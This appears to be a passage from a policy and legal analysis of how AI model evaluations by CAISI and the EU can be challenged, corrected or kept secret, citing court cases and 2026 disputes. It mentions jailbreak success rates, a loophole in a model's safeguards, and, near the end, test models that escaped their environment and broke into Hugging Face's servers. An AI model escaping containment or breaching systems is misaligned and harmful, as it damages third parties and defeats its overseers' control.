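In *Harkonen v. United States Department of Justice* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that OMB and the Justice Department could exclude press releases from the guidelines. A jury had convicted Scott Harkonen, a drug company executive, of fraud over a press release that exaggerated a clinical trial's results. The department then announced in its own press release that he had "lied to the public". Harkonen asked for corrections and sued when the department refused. Because press releases were excluded, the court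 did not consider whether the department's statements were true. The ruling makes it even harder to challenge Lutnick's 2025 announcement about DeepSeek.

The Ninth Circuit left open whether the act could ever support a lawsuit over other kinds of information. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, one of the atrazine petitioners, had already claimed in *D.C. Circuit Beats 9th Circuit to the Punch* (2010) that the D.C. Circuit had settled that question in its favour, because the Prime Time opinion described OMB's guidelines as "binding". The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wishful Thinking on the Right* was correct to reject this reading. A guideline can bind an agency without giving outsiders a right to enforce it, and the D.C. Circuit's 2015 decision left little room for the petitioner's interpretation.

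The exclusions may be easier to challenge now. Both courts deferred to OMB's definition of "dissemination" under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, so a judge today would have to interpret the word independently. But Congress told OMB to write the guidelines, and that instruction may still give OMB some discretion. A challenger who defeated an exclusion would also still need a right to sue.

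### When a report counts as a decision

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency's action is final if it both completes the agency's decision-making and either determines someone's rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. A published evaluation easily meets the first condition but usually fails the second.

In a January 1993 report, the EPA classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen and estimated that it killed about 3,000 American non-smokers a year through lung cancer. Tobacco companies sued that June. In 1998 a trial judge found that the EPA had illegally left the industry off an advisory committee, and struck down the classification and most of the report.

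In *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corporation v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), the Fourth Circuit threw out that judgment without deciding whether the science was right. Congress had authorised the EPA to do research under the relevant law but not to regulate, so the report imposed no duties on anyone. The government's property agency had cited the report when banning smoking in official vehicles, but the court treated the ban as that agency's own decision. The court also feared that if pressure on third parties were enough to justify a lawsuit, people could sue over almost anything the government published.

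A 1988 case about a government guide that ranked respirators is an even closer comparison for AI rankings. The D.C. Circuit held that manufacturers couldn't challenge the guide, even though customers might stop buying the lower-ranked products. In *Tozzi*, the same court distinguished the dioxin listing from the guide. A statute required the government to publish the list of carcinogens, and other regulations required manufacturers to put warnings on anything listed as a carcinogen. The department also had to follow a formal procedure to remove a substance from the list.

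CAISI's V4 Pro evaluation is much more like the respirator guide. That would change if GSA adopted a rule that automatically barred agencies from buying any model below a certain CAISI score. A low score would then have a legal consequence, so a developer could argue that it was reviewable, like the dioxin listing.

### How closely judges look at the science

A challenger who gets this far may still lose, because judges usually uphold an agency's technical judgement if it was reasonable, even if they would have decided differently. Brevet argued that the health department's criteria required studies of cancer in people, while the department had also relied on evidence of how dioxin acts in the body. The last paragraph of the criteria allowed such evidence, but the two sides disagreed about whether it applied to known carcinogens as well as suspected ones. The court accepted the department's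 interpretation that it did, partly because of how the paragraph was indented. Brevet lost even though one of the department's scientific advisory boards had voted against upgrading dioxin from a suspected to a known carcinogen.

The Supreme Court has since narrowed deference to agencies' interpretations of their own rules, but courts still defer to technical judgements, so CAISI's decision to give ARC-AGI-2 a fifth of the weight would probably survive. A contradiction in an agency's reasoning is easier to attack. In the glyphosate case, for example, the Ninth Circuit rejected the EPA's reasoning without having to decide whether the weedkiller caused cancer. Similarly, a judge could understand that an official had compared one model's average score with another's best of three, and ask why.

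### A report that harms only a reputation

The company that hosts V4 Pro would probably have standing to sue, but no good way to force a correction. The Information Quality Act gives it no right to a correction, and the evaluation has no direct legal consequences. The Ninth Circuit has also pointed out that people can't sue the government for publishing false or even defamatory information unless a statute allows it.

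The company's choice of court could matter a little. If it sued in Maryland, where NIST has its headquarters, the Fourth Circuit's decisions in the salt and tobacco cases would be binding. In Washington, it could cite *Tozzi* but would have to explain why the respirator case doesn't apply. It could also sue in the company's home state. It would have little hope of winning in any of these courts, so it would do better to persuade NIST or publish its own test.

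### A regulation that relies on an evaluation

If an agency bases a regulation on an evaluation, the regulation is a final decision and people it affects can challenge it. In the tobacco case, the government's lawyers suggested that the companies, which had chosen to challenge only the report, might have been able to challenge the ban on smoking in official vehicles.

A court would still give the agency a lot of discretion. In 2008 the EPA lowered its limit on ozone from 0.08 to 0.075 parts per million, although its scientific advisers had recommended 0.060 to 0.070. Industry and environmental groups both sued. The D.C. Circuit applied a highly deferential standard, according to Midpage's *Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency*. It upheld the health limit but made the EPA reconsider a separate limit for crops and other vegetation, because the agency had not properly determined how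 much protection they needed.

Suppose the Commerce Department proposed a regulation on Chinese open-weight models that relied on the joint assessment of Kimi K3. A developer should submit written objections during the public comment period, because courts usually ignore objections that nobody raised with the agency. It could point out, for example, that one success in ten attempts is weak evidence of how often the model can break into a network. The department would have to answer significant objections. The D.C. Circuit has also long required agencies to disclose the technical studies behind a proposed rule in time for public comment.

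Export controls are an important exception because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements for public comment and its general right to judicial review. If the government forced a developer to withdraw a model, as it did to Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, the developer would mostly have to argue that the order violated the Constitution or exceeded the government's powers, and showing that a test result was mistaken might not be enough.

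The government can also use a figure from a scientific report directly in court. In 2023 it sued the chemical company Denka, claiming that emissions from its plant endangered people nearby. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *United States of America v. Denka Performance Elastomer LLC* (2023), the government's threshold of 0.2 micrograms of chloroprene per cubic metre came from a 2010 EPA review. In such a case the defendant can dispute the figure, because the government has to prove its claim.

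### An exclusion from federal contracts

A supplier that the government excludes from contracts has much stronger grounds for a lawsuit, as the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War shows. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the department use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, and did not concern a CAISI evaluation. On 27 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

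*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives an excluded supplier 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had a right to sue that the Salt Institute lacked. It also presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Even so, in April the D.C. Circuit reminded Anthropic that it had to prove standing, and asked whether the government had taken a specific procurement action against it.

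In the same order, the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. It did agree to hear the case quickly.

At the hearing in May, two of the three judges doubted they could second-guess Hegseth. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas worried about the model's unpredictability and Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

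On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*) and held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling created uncertainty for other contractors.

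A month earlier, Anthropic had won a separate case in California over orders that affected the rest of the government and a parallel designation under a different law. The judge found that officials had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) said of the government's evidence that the "record is slim".

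On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had failed to give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

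If the government excluded a developer because of a CAISI test, the developer would have the same right to petition. But it would have to overcome the court's deference to the evaluators' technical judgement and the Secretary's judgement about security. A detailed evaluation could make the exclusion harder to overturn, since the government would no longer have a slim record. The evaluation could also help the developer. If CAISI had found no hidden malicious behaviour, for instance, the government would have to explain why it still considered the model dangerous.

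Another problem is that a court may take longer to rule than a model stays current. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's petition, even on an accelerated schedule, while GLM-5.2 was Z.ai's latest release for only 59 days.

### Fines under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's evaluations can lead to legal penalties, so the EU AI Act gives developers more protection than is available to someone criticised in a CAISI report. When the Commission requests access to a model, it must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. Except in urgent cases, Article 94 generally gives the developer at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure against it. The Commission must give the exact grounds for its decision and explain how to challenge it.

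The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has to show that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules, refused access, or failed to comply with a request for information or corrective action, so a bad test result alone isn't enough. Under Article 101, the Commission must also send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its response before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

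A developer could use that response to show that the evaluators had chosen the wrong settings or that their checks rejected correct answers. A customer or a company that hosts the model would not have the same rights. If the Commission published an unflattering evaluation but took no action, even the developer probably could not get it annulled, because EU courts normally review only acts with legal effects. For reports published without further action, European law is therefore closer to American law than one might expect from the fines.

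### The case for an enforceable right

A false official finding can do serious harm even if it changes nobody's legal duties. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supported the tobacco companies, argued in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* that businesses should be able to challenge a cancer label because it can severely damage them. The Fourth Circuit acknowledged that the EPA's report affected thousands of people's livelihoods, but said critics should use the political process. The political process works better for a large American industry than for a Chinese developer or a small hosting company. A court would also be independent of NIST, which decides complaints about its own work.

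Opponents worry that if companies already use correction requests to slow agencies down, as the Center for Progressive Reform warned, lawsuits would let them cause longer delays. The tobacco case lasted more than nine years, and for over four of them the companies could cite a judgment striking down the EPA's classification. Later reviews by health authorities, including the Surgeon General's in 2006, confirmed that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer. CAISI is so small that a single well-funded developer could occupy a large share of its staff with demands for documents.

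Courts could also make the science worse. The trial judge in the tobacco case concluded that the EPA would "very possibly" have decided differently if it had listened to the industry. That required him to predict how scientists would have responded to objections they had never heard. A judge choosing the right weight for ARC-AGI-2 would be in much the same position.

Congress could avoid most of these problems by creating a narrow right to a proper answer from NIST. A court could order NIST to reply by the legal deadline, address every argument and apply its exclusions correctly, but could not rewrite the finding. In the dispute over encryption, for example, a judge could have decided whether NIST was allowed to treat its report as research, and whether it had ignored Bernstein's argument about uncertainty, without working out how many processor cycles Classic McEliece needs. The finding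 would stay online during the case, so a developer couldn't suppress it just by suing.

This right would not help against an agency that gave a complete but unconvincing answer. It would still be a considerable improvement for a company like Prime Time, whose request the government never answered. Full review should remain available when a finding leads to a regulation or an exclusion. Congress should extend it to export controls that rely on an AI evaluation, with protection for classified evidence, because those controls can take a developer's product off the market.

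## When the evaluation itself is secret

Correction requests and lawsuits both start when someone reads a finding and thinks it is wrong. In 2026 the US government ordered a classified process for testing AI models and reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing some of its results. A private benchmark such as PortBench at least produces a public score that outsiders can question. If the score is secret too, a developer may still be able to argue with the evaluators in private, but buyers and independent researchers won't know there is anything to dispute.

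### Duties that begin with publication

The information-quality guidelines cover only what an agency disseminates, so an agency that never publishes an evaluation doesn't have to make it reproducible or answer requests to correct it. OMB's peer-review rules also apply only to scientific information that an agency plans to publish.

Those rules exempt certain information about national security, foreign affairs, and trade or treaty negotiations if following the rules would interfere with the need for secrecy or promptness. The exemption matters mainly when an agency wants to publish part of a classified evaluation. It doesn't forbid review, and an agency whose reviewers had security clearances would find it harder to argue that review threatened secrecy.

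The Gold Standard Science order also covers influential information that an agency doesn't publish, but the agency head can exempt national security work. An agency that expects criticism can therefore avoid most of its duties by keeping an evaluation secret. If it later publishes a conclusion from the secret work, the guidelines apply only to that conclusion.

### From the June order to the August framework

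On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for telling the public. NIST has only a consulting role.

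The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center doubted that developers would feel free to ignore the government's concerns. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the export-control directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide within 90 minutes. The department acted before the classified process could have been ready, apparently because another company had warned it about a loophole in the models' safeguards.

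On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the officials included the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the pause was to last while agencies carried out the order. They worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies.

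Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

On 3 August an unnamed White House official said the voluntary framework was finished but wouldn't describe its contents. The official reportedly added that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to the text.

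### What the publication halt covered

News organisations described the halt differently. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that it covered public reports on the capabilities of leading models. In November, ABC News carried a broader statement from the Associated Press that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". That can't be literally true, because CAISI published evaluations of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, Kimi K3 on 23 July and GLM-5.3 on 17 September.

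The government has not released the instruction. It most likely covered reports on leading American models and allowed CAISI to publish reports on Chinese ones, though officials may instead have made exceptions for particular reports.

Some American scores still appeared. The July report on GLM-5.2 includes results for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, although CAISI (2026) described its purpose as a comparison with "historical frontier AI models". There seems to be no evaluation whose main subject is a new American model.

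Even before the halt, the government rarely published evaluations of American models. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But the six CAISI evaluations described in earlier sections, from DeepSeek in September 2025 to GLM-5.3 a year later, were all of Chinese models, and three of them came out before the halt. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many reports on American models CAISI would have published without the halt.

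### How selective publication changes the picture

Suppose an agency tests 20 American and 20 Chinese models and finds a serious flaw in five of each. If it publishes only the Chinese results, readers will see five flawed Chinese models and no flawed American ones, even though every published sentence is true.

The assessment of Kimi K3 shows how this can affect a reader's view of relative risk. Its headline findings concern the Chinese model, but the most serious ExploitBench result concerns American models. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 failed to run an attacker's own code on any of the 41 bugs, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average. The assessment does not name those models. The institutes had switched off the American models' filters, which stay on in the public versions.

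Kimi K3 could still be the greater danger, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards, while an American developer can block a customer's account. To compare the risks, a reader would need to know how well the American safeguards work. In 2025 NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American reference models. Nine months later the government was worried enough about Fable's safeguards to have the model withdrawn. CAISI is not known to have published an evaluation of Fable, so readers can't tell whether the 8% figure is still a fair guide to American models.

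Selecting by result would be worse than selecting by country. Suppose two models are equally good and the standard error of the measured difference between them is four points. An agency that published only the tests that the American model won would report an average lead of:

4 × √(2/π) ≈ 3.2 points

There is no evidence that CAISI does this, and its V4 Pro evaluation reported DeepSeek's advantages in cost and mathematics. But CAISI has published only a few of its evaluations, so readers can't rule it out.

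CAISI could reduce the doubt by publishing a list of every completed evaluation, with the date, the developer's country, and the reason for withholding any result. If even a model's name were secret, the agency could publish totals instead. The government already publishes yearly counts of secret surveillance orders without revealing whom they target.

### Who decides what CAISI publishes

The informal reporting line to a White House office, which the Associated Press revealed on 8 November, makes the selection harder to trust. A formal arrangement would at least specify whether that office can delay a report, change its wording or only read it. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

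Transformer also reported that the White House had removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director in April, partly because of its hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. Officials can therefore influence who runs CAISI and what it publishes, so its staff have a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions. None of this shows that officials have altered a test result.

A bill before the House, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and require a study of moving it out of NIST. A legal mandate would make CAISI harder to abolish, but officials could still tell it to withhold its findings. To prevent another halt, Congress should require CAISI to publish its findings by dates announced in advance, with exceptions only for specific material that would cause harm. Agencies already announce release dates for figures such as the unemployment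 rate, so people notice if a release is missed.

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued four agencies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch was choosing, without legal authority, which companies could release their products.

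Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, its legal basis, the companies taking part and the rules for choosing trusted partners. It does not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds, so even a complete victory would not reveal any test results, though it would show how the government handles them.

The government first responded with 132 pages of records. On 15 September, Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite the September agreement (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

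An agency that withholds records in such a case normally has to list each one and explain why it was withheld, as Protect Democracy (2026) pointed out in its August request. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the list contains the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft of an executive order, and 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners. The government relied on four exemptions to withhold them.

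| Exemption | What it protects | Records | Strength of the government's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | Framework and messages | Uncertain for the framework, which an official reportedly called unclassified |
| 3 | Information that another law keeps confidential, here a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information | Framework and messages | Weaker for the framework, because the law mainly protects what companies share about threats |
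| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information | Messages | Good, if they reveal the developers' customer lists |
| 5 | Legal advice and internal deliberations | Framework and draft order | Good for the draft, weaker for a finished framework that companies have seen |

Exemption 1 is the most important for AI evaluations. The D.C. Circuit (2025) explained that it covers information that meets the criteria of Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, and that officials have properly classified under that order. The order forbids classifying information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment. Officials can classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official directs the process and each document is considered separately. The court may therefore need to know when the government classified the framework and who made that decision.

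The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in another case that judges review an agency's refusal afresh, read the exemptions narrowly and put the burden of proof on the agency. In practice, judges give considerable weight to an agency's predictions about national security.

The agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the secret part. The government said none of the 60 pages contained such a part. That is hard to believe of the framework, because the executive order had already made the framework's main terms public, including the 30-day limit. A judge could settle this by reading the seven pages in private. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

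Someone could also request a particular CAISI result. A finished score is a fact rather than a deliberation, so exemption 5 would be a poor reason to withhold it. The government could still classify the score or argue that it revealed a developer's secrets. A requester who obtained the score could not use the Information Quality Act to get it corrected, because releasing a record on request does not count as dissemination.

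### The case for secrecy

A classified test may involve far more dangerous material than a public benchmark, because a model such as Mythos can find new bugs in software that hospitals and banks still use. Even naming the affected product could tell attackers where to look.

A test may also reveal what American intelligence agencies know. If evaluators copy the methods of a foreign hacking group, publishing the tasks could show the group that the NSA has been watching it. If an informant told evaluators about hidden behaviour in a Chinese model, publishing the finding could put the informant in danger.

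Developers have secrets too, and the government depends on their cooperation. The June order promises them confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. A company that expected an embarrassing public report might refuse to hand over an unreleased model, leaving the government unable to have it tested before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that federal systems holding so many details of models and cyber threats could attract attackers. That risk is a reason to limit how many people, including reviewers, have access.

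### Separating findings from dangerous detail

These are good reasons to withhold attack transcripts, task lists and sources, but rarely to withhold every finding. In July 2026 UK AISI published the results of hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a general description of the tasks. It has also published results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Readers learned how far the models got in a simulated attack without learning how to carry one out.

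Developers and outside experts have shown that such work can be done quickly. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published a separate analysis of about 1,300 transcripts the same day. Because the incident was already public, the investigators had less to protect than they would in an intelligence operation, but they still had to describe a real attack without giving others a guide to it.

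On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models that separates five public findings from a classified annex. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the public part drew on hearings, agency advisories and classified briefings. The public part of an AI evaluation should also identify which conclusions depend on the annex, so that readers know which ones they can check.

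The same division would work for most CAISI tests. The agency could publish the model's exact version, the type of task, the number of attempts, the score and its margin of error, while keeping the prompts and transcripts in an annex. A few findings would have to stay secret altogether, such as one that only an informant could have supplied.

### Checks on a classified evaluation

Secret evaluations are as likely to contain mistakes as public ones. The cybersecurity agency that helps lead the new process has lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center. Five kinds of check could help.

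| Check | What it could correct | What it could not correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared outside reviewers | Faulty scoring, weak statistics and overconfident conclusions | Misleading public statements, unless the reviewers may speak publicly |
| Inspectors general | Broken procedures, missing records and improper pressure | A poor technical judgement that followed the rules |
| Congressional committees | Unjustified secrecy, lack of money and misleading briefings | Most technical errors |
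| Delayed release | The public record, and old scores that evaluators still use for comparison | Decisions that officials have already made |
| Public summaries with stated confidence | Exaggerated claims about the result | Errors in the secret evidence |

**Cleared reviewers** are the only ones on the list who could routinely find a scoring error before officials act on it. In 2006 JASON, a group of independent scientists with security clearances, reviewed classified research on how plutonium ages in nuclear weapons. It agreed that the plutonium in most designs would last more than a century, and the government published a short unclassified version of the report. Reviewers of AI evaluations would have to work faster, because the framework allows at most 30 days with a model, so they should approve the tests in advance. They should also have the right to say publicly whether they agree with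 the result.

UK AISI would be an obvious choice for an independent test, since it already works with CAISI. But Conner noted that nobody outside the process knew whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, developers could not share their models with UK AISI, one of the most experienced potential critics of the secret process.

**Inspectors general** investigate their own agencies and can see most of the records, including classified ones. The Commerce Department's inspector general could ask who ordered the publication halt and whether anyone pressed CAISI to change a finding. An inspector general may find that an agency skipped a required review without judging whether the science was right, as in the EPA's greenhouse gas case. Inspectors general also can't force an agency to follow their advice, and their jobs aren't fully secure.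 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

**Congressional committees** can demand classified briefings, hold hearings and cut an agency's budget. They have few staff who could find a faulty check in a hacking test, and the members' political interests affect what they look for. Committees are better at comparing what an agency told the public with what it knew. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and a public version. In 2004, after the United States had invaded Iraq, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the public version had left out many of the caveats and so misrepresented the agencies' judgements.

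**Delayed release** works best if an event triggers it. CAISI could publish an exploit test once developers had fixed the bugs, and a test of an unreleased model once the model was on sale. It should also set a final date for release, perhaps a year after the test. The usual periods for classified documents are much too long. The normal period is ten years if officials can't choose an earlier date. A result released in December 2026 after ten years would predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

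Public summaries can come out while a result still matters, and publishing them restores the agency's duty to correct published errors. A cleared reviewer should compare the summary's caveats with those in the full version, to avoid repeating the mistake over Iraq. American intelligence agencies already have suitable rules for the wording. They define "likely" as a probability of 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%, and they state separately how confident they are in the evidence.

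A public summary of a test like The Last Ones might read, "We have high confidence that this model can take over a small, undefended network without human help. We have low confidence in any estimate of how often it would succeed against a defended one." An official who then announced that the model could shut down the power grid would contradict the summary, and critics could point this out without seeing the secret document.
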